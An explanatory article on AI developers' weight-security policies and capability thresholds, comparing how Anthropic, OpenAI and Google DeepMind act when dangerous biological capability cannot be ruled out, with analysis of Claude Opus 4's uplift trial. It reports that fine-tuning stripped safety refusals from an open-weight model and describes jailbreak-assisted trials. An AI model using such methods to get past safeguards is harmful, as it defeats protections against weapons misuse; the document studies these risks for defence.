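# Activating weight-security standards as a precaution when dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

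## Why developers protect model weights, and what a capability threshold does

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections than it had applied to any earlier model. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that the model had done well enough on tests that the company "could not rule out the need" for the stronger standard. It had not found that Opus 4 could significantly help a person with basic scientific training obtain or make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic called the step precautionary and said it might lift the protections if further testing showed that the model did not need them.

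One part of the protections controls what people can get out of the model through Anthropic's service, and the other guards the model itself against theft.

### What a thief gets

Language models like those behind Claude and ChatGPT consist mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text through it and gradually adjusting the weights to improve its output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and adjust the weights further.

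*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, focuses solely on weights because they hold the results of everything that makes a leading model expensive to develop. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that using a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A group that wanted to build an equivalent model from nothing would need the data, computing power and research behind it. According to RAND, a group that steals the weights needs only enough computing power to run them and knowledge of the model's layout, which it may be able to infer from the weights.

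The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which helps defenders somewhat because so large a file is hard to move unnoticed. But a theft cannot be undone. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

Developers have two main ways to stop a model from giving dangerous help. They use refusal training to teach it to decline certain requests, and they run a classifier guard, a separate model that reads inputs and outputs and blocks anything in a forbidden category. They also use the ordinary tools of online services, such as logs, account bans and quick fixes when somebody finds a way through. All of this depends on the model running on servers that the developer controls or supervises. A thief who takes the main model's weights does not get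 the classifier guard, and the developer does not see what the thief asks.

Refusals are trained into the weights, so a stolen copy keeps them, but a determined thief can remove them with further training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tested this on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, which had been through extensive safety training. After further training, the model refused close to 0% of unsafe prompts and kept its scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. This took only mild tuning of the training settings. The researchers had OpenAI's skills and equipment, which a thief may lack, so the experiment is better evidence of how little resistance safety training offers than of how many people could overcome it. The paper also cites several earlier studies, going back to 2023, that removed safeguards from other open-weight models.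 Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that tests of a model's resistance to misuse may be impossible to pass once outsiders hold the weights, because further training removes safeguards so easily.

Theft of model weights is especially serious when the model could help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic consulted people with long experience in biosecurity and concluded that a model would add most to the danger by giving long, repeated help with processes that are prone to failure, and much less by supplying isolated facts, many of which are already public. Its safeguards therefore aim chiefly to block universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past them across many questions. Someone with a stolen copy does not need a jailbreak, because they have what Anthropic called "persistent and unfettered access".

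Anthropic's weapons threshold describes someone with perhaps an undergraduate science degree, who is unlikely to be the person who breaks into a data centre. Theft adds to the danger if a more capable group takes the weights and then uses them, sells them or lets them spread. RAND judges that the barrier to misuse is low after that. Anthropic set out to protect its weights from groups including terrorist organisations, organised cybercriminals and corporate spies.

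### Two kinds of protection

Developers separate safeguards on use from safeguards against theft. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, call the first deployment measures and the second containment measures. Anthropic groups its requirements into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a Deployment Standard and a Security Standard. ASL-2 was the baseline for all its models until Opus 4. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard requires the model, as Anthropic serves it, to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. The ASL-3 Security Standard requires the company to be highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal the weights.

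A capability threshold can require the Security Standard without the Deployment Standard. In the version of Anthropic's policy that applied when Opus 4 came out, the weapons threshold required both ASL-3 standards. A threshold for models able to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher required the Security Standard and a written case on the risk of models pursuing their own goals, but not the Deployment Standard. A thief can take the weights as soon as they exist, which may be months before any customer can misuse the model. Anthropic therefore made continued training depend on the Security Standard, whatever the state of the deployment safeguards.

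OpenAI sets its threshold slightly differently. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and OpenAI does not deploy such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. OpenAI requires the risks to be sufficiently minimized during development only at a more dangerous level, Critical, whether or not it plans to release the model.

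### If-then commitments

Classifier guards use computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, and tight security slows down the researchers who work with the weights every day. Developers have therefore looked for a rule that reserves the strictest measures for the models that need them. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the rule most of them settled on, a promise made in advance that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, certain mitigations must accompany it. In Anthropic's example, if a model knows enough biology to help make a dangerous weapon, the company must bring in stricter safeguards against misuse and weight theft.

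The "if" half of such a promise is a capability threshold. Anthropic defines it as a level of ability, specified beforehand, that signals when a model reaches it that risk has risen meaningfully under the existing safeguards and that the developer needs to upgrade them. Stelling and colleagues, who borrow their terms from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, describe the same structure as a pair of thresholds, one for risk and one for control. A developer that reaches the first must meet the second. For this to work, they say, the developer should build in a safety margin, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and commit to pausing development or deployment if it cannot reach the required level of control.

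Companies publish these promises in documents generally known as safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that nine contain capability thresholds and eleven contain commitments on weight security. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34%. They also criticized vague commitments that make it hard to tell in advance what a company will do. Some of the promises now have legal weight because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a large developer's own framework, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

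### RAND's five security levels

If the "then" half demands better security, somebody has to decide how much better, and that depends on who might try to get in. RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system at each level should stop. To develop them, RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, compiled 38 ways of getting at the weights, and assessed which kinds of attacker could carry out each. A system at SL3 must also meet all the requirements of SL1 and SL2, and the other levels build on each other in the same way.

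| Level | Attacks the system should stop | Who might mount them |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on untargeted or low-priority operations |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
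| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most cyber-capable institutions | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

RAND defines a system at any of the first four levels as one that "can likely thwart" the attacks in question, and a system at SL5 as one that "could plausibly" be claimed to do so. The experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some held that the SL3 measures would already suffice against everyone, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND offered its lists of measures as a guide for security teams and expressly not as a compliance regime. It also took no position on which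 level a given model needs, so the developers' thresholds have to determine that.

In 2024 RAND judged SL5, the top security level, to be "currently not possible". Anthropic (2026) repeated that judgement when explaining why it might be unable to meet its own most demanding safeguards without help from governments and other companies. The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), drafted with AI laboratories and government partners, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as building facilities and procuring hardware.

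Anthropic's ASL-3 is not equivalent to RAND's SL3, despite the shared number. Anthropic cites RAND's report as guidance to follow where appropriate, but defines its Security Standard by its own list of attackers. Like RAND's description of SL3, the list covers criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate espionage. However, RAND's SL3 is meant to hold against employees in general, while Anthropic excludes those who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic also excludes states that target the company specifically. The wording for ASL-2 is closer to RAND's, since Anthropic describes a system that can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers, which is nearly how RAND describes SL2. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimized" does not refer to any class of attacker, so it gives no basis for placing High on RAND's scale. Google DeepMind refers to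 RAND's levels directly, and its Frontier Safety Framework has recommended security "generally aligned with" levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on the capability.

### Ruled out, ruled in, or neither

Under an if-then commitment, the developer has to test whether a model has reached the capability threshold, and the tests may not give a clear yes or no. If they show that the model is safely below the threshold, the developer has ruled it out and the existing protections can stay. Anthropic reached this conclusion about Claude Sonnet 3.7, the predecessor of Opus 4, while noting that it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. If the tests show that the model has reached the threshold, the developer has ruled it in and the stronger protections apply without further argument.

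A developer may be unable to show either that a model is safely below a capability threshold or that it has crossed it. One reason is the safety margin, since a model can be below the threshold but too close to it to be called safely below. The larger reason is that the quick tests mostly measure knowledge, and failing a knowledge test is more informative than passing one. A student who fails a written chemistry exam is not ready to run a laboratory, but a student who passes may or may not be. Anthropic said its models had reached this position, which it called a "zone of ambiguity". It said they pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not a strong argument that the risk is high.

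In its 2025 policy, Anthropic had warned that there might be "a substantial period" in which it could not rule out the risk even though a model was not demonstrably close to the threshold. It committed to treating such a model as though it had crossed the threshold. Precautionary activation means applying a threshold's protections to a model without knowing whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic did this with Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI did it that summer with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, and then with GPT-5.

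## Writing the rule: what must be shown, and by whom

Anthropic had decided in advance what it would do if it could not tell whether a model had crossed the weapons threshold. OpenAI's framework left that decision to the company's leadership when the case arose. The difference comes down to the burden of proof. If a model gets stronger protections only after somebody shows that it is dangerous, unclear test results leave its protections unchanged. If the developer must instead show that the model is safe without stronger protections, unclear results require the developer to add them.

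### Yellow lines and red lines

A capability threshold is a red line. No developer can directly test whether somebody could make a weapon with a model's help, so developers may set a yellow line using the tests they do have. The yellow line is the score above which they can no longer rule out the danger. A model that scores higher is in the zone of ambiguity, and the developer has to investigate further or assume the model has crossed the red line. METR has published a sample policy that similarly separates "Pre-Hazard Thresholds" from "Hazardous Capability Thresholds".

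The yellow line is a test score and the red line is an ability in the real world, so nobody can directly measure the distance between them. A yellow line far below the red one stops harmless models, while one too close to it may let a dangerous model through. Anthropic tried to quantify the gap in its first policy.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In its September 2023 policy, Anthropic measured its safety buffer in effective compute, roughly the computing power that a model would have taken to train if training techniques had not improved. It promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months. It wanted the tests to trigger "at slightly lower capability levels than those we are concerned about", and aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that a model that had only just triggered the tests would need about six times as much effective compute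 to become dangerous.

The buffer had to be larger than the testing interval. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute and the buffer is six, so the tests trigger at 10. A model tested just short of 10 units passes, and Anthropic may then train it up to almost 40 before testing again. The tests now trigger at two thirds of the dangerous level, so training can continue for a while as the evaluators finish. With a buffer of three, the model would become dangerous at 30 units, between one test and the next.

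Once a test triggered, Anthropic bore the burden of proof. If the ASL-3 containment measures, which mainly protected the weights, were ready, Anthropic had to activate them before training any further. If they were not ready, it had to pause training and find out whether the test had been too cautious. It could resume without the measures only after confirming that the model did not pose the higher level of risk or come close to it, and rewriting the tests and the policy. If a model had already passed the danger level during training, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and its executives would consider deleting them.

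All this depended on tests that Anthropic had only partly written. For models acting autonomously, it listed five sample tasks and set the yellow line at passing half of them, counting a task as passed if the model managed it once in ten tries. For biological weapons, it defined only the red line, which was that access to the model "would substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" compared with search engines and textbooks, and it was still developing the tests with outside experts.

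A year later Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported that the tests in one unnamed domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged the risk minimal, because capabilities were still improving fairly smoothly with scale, but dropped the sixfold figure from the policy. It also stopped naming the tests in advance, because fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

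### Doubt counts as crossing the line

The next version took effect in October 2024 and, with small revisions, lasted until February 2026. Anthropic now had to make an affirmative case that a model's capabilities "fall sufficiently far below the Capability Thresholds" for the ASL-2 protections to remain appropriate. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. The glossary likewise defined the ASL-3 Standard as the safeguards required when a model "cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate".

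To make the case, Anthropic had to identify the most likely and serious ways of misusing the model, and argue convincingly that it had left no substantial risk untested. Its tests had to give "strong evidence that the model does not have the requisite skills". Its researchers had to try to draw out the model's abilities with the resources of a realistic attacker. They had to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were possible, so they had to test versions without safety training. They also had to forecast how far further training and better techniques might raise the results before the next full round of tests. Anthropic left some margin for a thief who improves a stolen model in the months after testing. The possibility of theft therefore affected the assessment of the model's capability as well as the choice of protections.

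If any part of this case failed for the weapons threshold, both ASL-3 standards applied. Anthropic then had to make the same kind of case to rule out the next higher threshold, which concerned substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Uncertainty about the first threshold could therefore be enough to require the standards.

The weak point of the rule is the word "sufficiently", which Anthropic did not quantify. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, made "the ultimate determination". They had to report a decision to deploy to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, but did not need approval from either. Anthropic's policy was to seek comments from outside experts, generally to improve later assessments, and the two executives would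 only "likely" seek them before a high-stakes decision. So Anthropic bore the burden of proof and also judged whether it had met it.

A case from another domain shows how much room for judgment that left. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Read strictly, the test was whether Anthropic could show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, which is harder than concluding that it had not crossed it. Anthropic kept to its conclusion but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much like the written case that crossing the threshold would have required. It had promised such reports for all models clearly more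 capable than Opus 4.5.

### OpenAI's finding of High capability

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines High capability in biology and chemistry as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats. "Counterfactual" here means beyond what novices could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold at the time used the online resources of 2023 as its baseline, and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to work. Both companies fixed the baseline date, so a model does not look safer just because rival models have since become equally helpful.

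OpenAI's yellow line is its "indicative threshold", a score on automated tests that the company sets in advance as a sign that a model "may have reached" a capability threshold. OpenAI does not publish the scores in its framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the framework does not discuss the details of the capability tests either.

Passing the yellow line does not by itself settle whether a model is High, because that finding "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for "deep dive" research such as expert testing or laboratory studies. If the automated tests stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model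 is not High and recommend no further action. The framework does not require the group to treat a model as High because the evidence is unclear. It does promise that OpenAI will start to work on safeguards before any formal finding if a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, but this is a much weaker commitment than having to apply them.

This gap is more serious because OpenAI's framework treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Users may later find better methods. If OpenAI is right, a low score cannot fully exclude the danger, and some doubt will remain about every capable model. OpenAI says it incorporates this uncertainty into its assessments but does not say how much uncertainty would change a finding.

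The advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, appoints the group's members and can decide without it. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. Who runs the tests is also disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, while OpenAI says the team remains.

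Once OpenAI finds that a model has reached High, it requires "appropriate security controls" during development, while safeguards against misuse can wait until release. A late finding therefore matters more for the weights than for customers, because the weights are exposed until then. The wording for Critical is stricter and extends the safeguards during development to models that are only "forecasted to reach" that level.

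OpenAI has since tightened security because of doubt about a Critical capability. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It introduced stricter controls, including stronger protection and encryption of the weights, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. By 1 September, it had enough evidence to say in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. OpenAI presented the August measures as an application of the same principle it had applied to biology in 2025. At the High level, though, OpenAI follows this principle in practice without being required to by its written policy.

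OpenAI still judged Astra against that text. In a separate May document on how it meets new laws in California and the European Union, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. In August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards in training as well as deployment.

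### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind puts a yellow line in front of its red lines, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. The mid-2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework provides for early-warning tests with an alert threshold, a score meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before Google tests it again. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level allows for the time between tests, much as Anthropic's buffer did, but Google does not express it as a multiple of computing power. When a model sets off an alert, Google assesses how close it has come to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which can range from further testing to putting deployment on hold. The alert does not automatically trigger the protections of the critical level.

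In August 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer before answering. In the model card, which describes a model's test results and limits, Google reported that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for the first critical level on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model at that level could significantly help people with few resources cause mass casualties. Google did not find that Deep Think had reached the critical level itself, but it continued its evaluation and put mitigations in place as a precaution.

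Google's step resembles the one Anthropic took with Opus 4 three months earlier, but Anthropic's policy required it, while Google chose it as part of a response plan. Google's framework ties its recommended RAND security levels to the critical capability levels, so an alert alone does not commit the company to protecting the weights better.

### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Anthropic replaced its rule in February 2026, partly because unclear test results made a weak case for action by anyone else. In version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July, Anthropic lists its own plans alongside its recommendations for the whole industry. One recommendation covers any developer whose model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that the developer "make a strong argument" that individuals and relatively small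 teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using the developer's products or by stealing the weights.

The earlier rule depended on what the model could do, so a developer could avoid the stronger protections by showing that the model was weak. The new one depends on how likely people are to cause harm once the protections are in place. Anthropic no longer wants to define future safeguards by a list of controls, which it now considers "overly rigid". It admits that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, and says that third parties would ideally decide which arguments are adequate. For now, it requires outside review of its own risk reports only if the Trust asks for it, or if a report both covers models that can automate AI research and leaves out important information.

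Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation but does not guarantee it, because it says it cannot commit alone to industry-wide standards. It promises to delay development until it has a strong argument, but only if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Its own plan for the known-weapons threshold is to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections it already has.

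Version 3.4 has no equivalent of the old promise to treat a model as though it had crossed the threshold when that was in doubt. For known weapons this may matter little in practice, as long as Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections in place. It matters more at the next threshold, for novel weapons. There, Anthropic plans to extend protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3 to more kinds of use, while it recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". The policy has no instruction for a developer that cannot tell whether it has reached that threshold.

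At the lower threshold, the recommendation on weight security is also looser than Anthropic's own practice. It mentions precautions against "opportunistic" theft, and Anthropic used that word in 2025 for the attackers its ASL-2 security should stop. A company that followed only the recommendation might therefore protect its weights less well than Anthropic protected those of Opus 4.

### The rules compared

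| Design | Who carries the burden of proof | What happens under doubt | Does weight security follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Nobody while the model stays below the preset scores; Anthropic once a test triggers | Training pauses unless the ASL-3 measures are ready | Yes, unless Anthropic confirms that the test was too cautious |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Anthropic, which must show that the model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold | Anthropic acts as though the model had crossed | Yes, the ASL-3 Security Standard applies |
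| OpenAI, April 2025, High level | In effect, whoever argues that the model has reached High; leadership decides | The advisory group may ask for more research; protection is allowed but not required | Only after a finding of High, and then during development too |
| Google DeepMind, mid-2025 | The tests must first reach the alert threshold; Google then judges how close the model is | Google draws up a response plan | Not automatically; the recommended security levels belong to the critical levels |
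| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | The developer, which should argue that the risk is low; Anthropic binds itself to this only in limited cases | No general rule; Anthropic plans to keep its existing ASL-3 protections | Yes for known weapons, under Anthropic's own plan |

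## Testing and deciding: Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first faced a doubtful case in spring 2025, as it prepared to release Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. It put Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standards and left Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), published with the models, contains the test results behind both decisions.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested the models and wrote a report on what they could do. A second internal team criticised the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided. The red team tested several snapshots of each model from different stages of training, including "helpful-only" versions that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The report compiled the scores of all the snapshots.

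The weapons threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic itself tested only for biological ones. It relied on the British and American government AI institutes for chemical risks. For nuclear and radiological risks it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, and Anthropic does not publish those results. The public evidence for both decisions is therefore almost entirely about biology.

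### Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the choice to prepare early

Anthropic had released its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under ASL-2, although several test results were no longer reassuring. The *Claude 3.7 system card* reports that the model beat human experts on a virology test and did so well on a set of laboratory-biology questions that Anthropic no longer considered them a valid way to rule out dangerous capability. The model scored 69.7% on a long virology task. Anthropic's thresholds for that task were below 50% to rule out dangerous capability and above 80% to rule it in, so the result was inconclusive.

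Anthropic ruled out the weapons threshold anyway, largely because nobody in its trials produced a convincing plan without mistakes that would have ruined a real attempt, even with the model's help. It judged Sonnet 3.7 to be "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, but saw "a substantial probability" that the next model would need ASL-3 safeguards.

After that launch, Anthropic decided to give its next most capable model the stronger protections even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before they were required and to start finding their faults. This decision makes it harder to describe Opus 4 as a model whose test results triggered a rule. Anthropic's release announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, describes a policy that requires the higher standard in cases of doubt but also "allows us to err on the side of caution".

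Both descriptions led to the same decision on Opus 4 because the protections were ready. Anthropic never had to choose between delaying a release and breaking its rule, which would have been a harder test of the policy. The results mattered more for deciding whether Sonnet 4 could stay at ASL-2 and whether Opus 4 needed the stricter ASL-4.

### The uplift trial

Most of Anthropic's tests gave the model questions or tasks, but the uplift trial measured what people could do with its help. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards, with extended reasoning and research tools, but received no advice on how to use them. Anthropic recruited the participants through the contracting firms Sepal AI and Mercor.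 Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric that Anthropic has not published.

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI companies and lists Anthropic as the only one to report a human uplift trial.

Anthropic divided each group's average score by the control group's and compared the ratio with two thresholds from its threat analysis. At a ratio of 2.8 or less, the added risk would stay acceptable, and at 5 or more it would be significant.

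| Group | Average score | Uplift over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Opus 4 therefore fell below the lower line. A group averaging 70% would have reached it, and the Opus 4 group was seven points short, compared with 28 points for the Sonnet 4 group. On a literal reading of that line, the risk was acceptable. But the policy required a model to be sufficiently far below the threshold, and Anthropic found the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

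All the participants had critical failures, as they had in the trials of Sonnet 3.7. In February, Anthropic had given this as one of its main reasons for calling Sonnet 3.7's uplift limited, but it was not enough to clear Opus 4. Anthropic later reported that participants using Opus 4 made substantially fewer such errors than the control group.

The upper threshold of 5 times the control group's score may have been impossible to reach. If the rubric stops at 100%, a perfect plan would score only four times the control group's 25%. Ho and Berg (2025) raised this problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, and noted that Anthropic had not stated the range of possible scores. Stein-Perlman (2025) called the trial's thresholds "absurd" in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

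Anthropic had derived both thresholds for a "real-world" trial and then applied similar ones to the written exercise. It considered this conservative because a written plan leaves out laboratory skill, materials and persistence, and help with writing one probably overstates help with carrying it out. But a score with a maximum also shrinks large measured improvements, which makes the same thresholds less conservative than they look. Anthropic gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative to the upper threshold, without defining it. Ho and Berg suggest that it may be the gap between the two groups' scores as a share of the assisted group's score, which would make it equivalent to the 5-times threshold and equally out of reach. It might instead refer to the average score of 80% that Anthropic had set for Sonnet 3.7 as a sign of ASL-3 capability, which a model could reach. Unless Anthropic meant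 that score, the trial could rule out dangerous capability or leave it in doubt, but could not confirm it.

### How precise the ratio is

Because each group had so few people, both averages and the ratio between them are uncertain. The amount of uncertainty depends on what the figures after the ± signs mean, which Anthropic does not explain alongside the results. They could be standard deviations, which describe how much individual scores vary within a group, or standard errors, which describe how far the group's average may be from the true one. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, so in a group of nine it is a third as large.

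If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a spread of 13 points gives a standard error of about 4.3 points, which is 17% of the control group's score and 7% of the Opus 4 group's. Adding the squares of these percentages and taking the square root gives an error of about 19% in the ratio. A rough 95% range for the ratio is then 1.8 to 3.6 (2.53 divided and multiplied by 1.44). If the ± figures are already standard errors, the same method gives a range of 0.8 to 7.6, which does not exclude the possibility that Opus 4 gave no help.

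The ± figures are almost certainly not standard errors. In a group of nine, a standard error of 13 points implies a standard deviation of 39. With an average score of 25%, that would require a few people with only internet access to have written nearly perfect plans while most of the others scored close to zero. This does not fit with every participant hitting critical failures. Anthropic also reported figures of up to ± 21 points for Sonnet 3.7, but on a scale from 0 to 100 the standard error of a group of eight or more cannot exceed about 19.

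The ± figures are most likely standard deviations, since Anthropic attaches them to the participants' scores. They might instead be 95% margins of error, which is how Anthropic describes the ± figures on its refusal rates elsewhere in the same document. All the ranges below assume nine people per group, and a stricter calculation for such small groups would widen them slightly.

| Meaning of ± | Range for Opus 4 | Range for Sonnet 4 |
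|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation (most likely) | 1.8 to 3.6 times | 1.2 to 2.5 times |
| 95% margin of error | 1.4 to 4.4 times | 0.9 to 3.0 times |
| Standard error (very unlikely) | 0.8 to 7.6 times | 0.5 to 5.3 times |

All three ranges for Opus 4 include 2.8. Even on the most likely reading of the figures, a trial of this size would give a ratio of 2.53 or less nearly three times in ten if the true ratio were 2.8. Anthropic's "sufficiently close" was therefore a fair description of the result, although the company did not publish such a calculation. Sonnet 4's range stays below 2.8 only if the figures are standard deviations.

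Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group. If its eight to ten members had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been almost 2.9 with the same plans from the Opus 4 group. Grading also affects the ratio. Anthropic first reported an uplift of about 2.1 times for Sonnet 3.7, which fell to 1.53 after Deloitte updated its rubric. That drop is about twice the gap between Opus 4's ratio and the threshold.

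Outsiders cannot check the grading without the rubric. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting such tests, and cites this trial as valuable evidence whose worth "may be limited if third parties cannot scrutinize the methodology". Its checklist, written for question-based benchmarks, calls for measures of uncertainty and a statement of which results would rule a capability in or out. Anthropic gave both for the trial, but it did not define its ± figures, and its upper threshold may have been unreachable. *STREAM* accepts that publishing some details could help attackers, and suggests that developers give these to an independent body that can vouch for them.

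Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a separate trial that is more directly relevant to stolen weights. In it, 24 novices with science backgrounds but no experience in biology had up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The group using the model without safeguards scored significantly higher than the other two. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even though it was given an extra day because of technical problems.

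Anthropic called the results preliminary and warned that other jailbreaks may weaken a model less than this one did. Still, in this small comparison only the unprotected group benefited from its access, which was roughly what a thief would have after removing the refusals from a stolen model. The jailbreak group had what a persistent customer might get through the service.

### Experts, virology tasks and knowledge questions

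Deloitte staff with long biosecurity experience also spent three days in extended conversations with the models, looking for places where a model could get an attacker past an obstacle. Anthropic asked them whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk, but set no numerical threshold. They found substantially higher risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of the process, while Sonnet 4 offered some improvement, but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried before.

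The remaining tests measured the models on their own, often with access to search or biology software.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology troubleshooting questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the line | Above the line |
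| Questions about biological weapons | Expert level on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Four sets of laboratory-biology questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Approaching human level |
| Designing DNA orders that evade screening | Full success for one pathogen | No full success | No full success |

The two long virology tasks were probably the closest of these to real work. Each concerned a different biological agent and required both a design and laboratory protocols, and a model had to get every part right to succeed completely. Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task, above the threshold Anthropic had set for ruling a model in. Anthropic wrote that the results increased its level of concern, but did not discuss that this score had crossed the threshold.

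Anthropic had some grounds for not treating this score as decisive. It counts the model's best result in five attempts, and an attacker may not know which of five answers is correct. Anthropic made that argument about another biology test, where it preferred average scores to best scores. Elsewhere it says that ruling a model in should take "consistent, reliable performance", usually in a trial with human participants. Most of the improvement on the first task also came from the design part, not the laboratory protocols. Even so, applying the published thresholds mechanically would have ruled Opus 4 out on the uplift trial and in on the first virology task. Anthropic judged the results as a whole and found that it could not tell whether the model should be ruled in or out.

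The knowledge questions added little evidence. Opus 4 matched or beat specialists with doctorates on about half of the weapons questions, slightly fewer than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic attributed some of the variation to human graders and considered the test unreliable. Its document on Sonnet 3.7 gives that model's score as 17 of 33, while the later one gives 18. The threshold of 27 is also very high for a test about helping novices, since a model could fall well short of it and still know far more than a novice. Stein-Perlman considered this threshold, among others, absurd.

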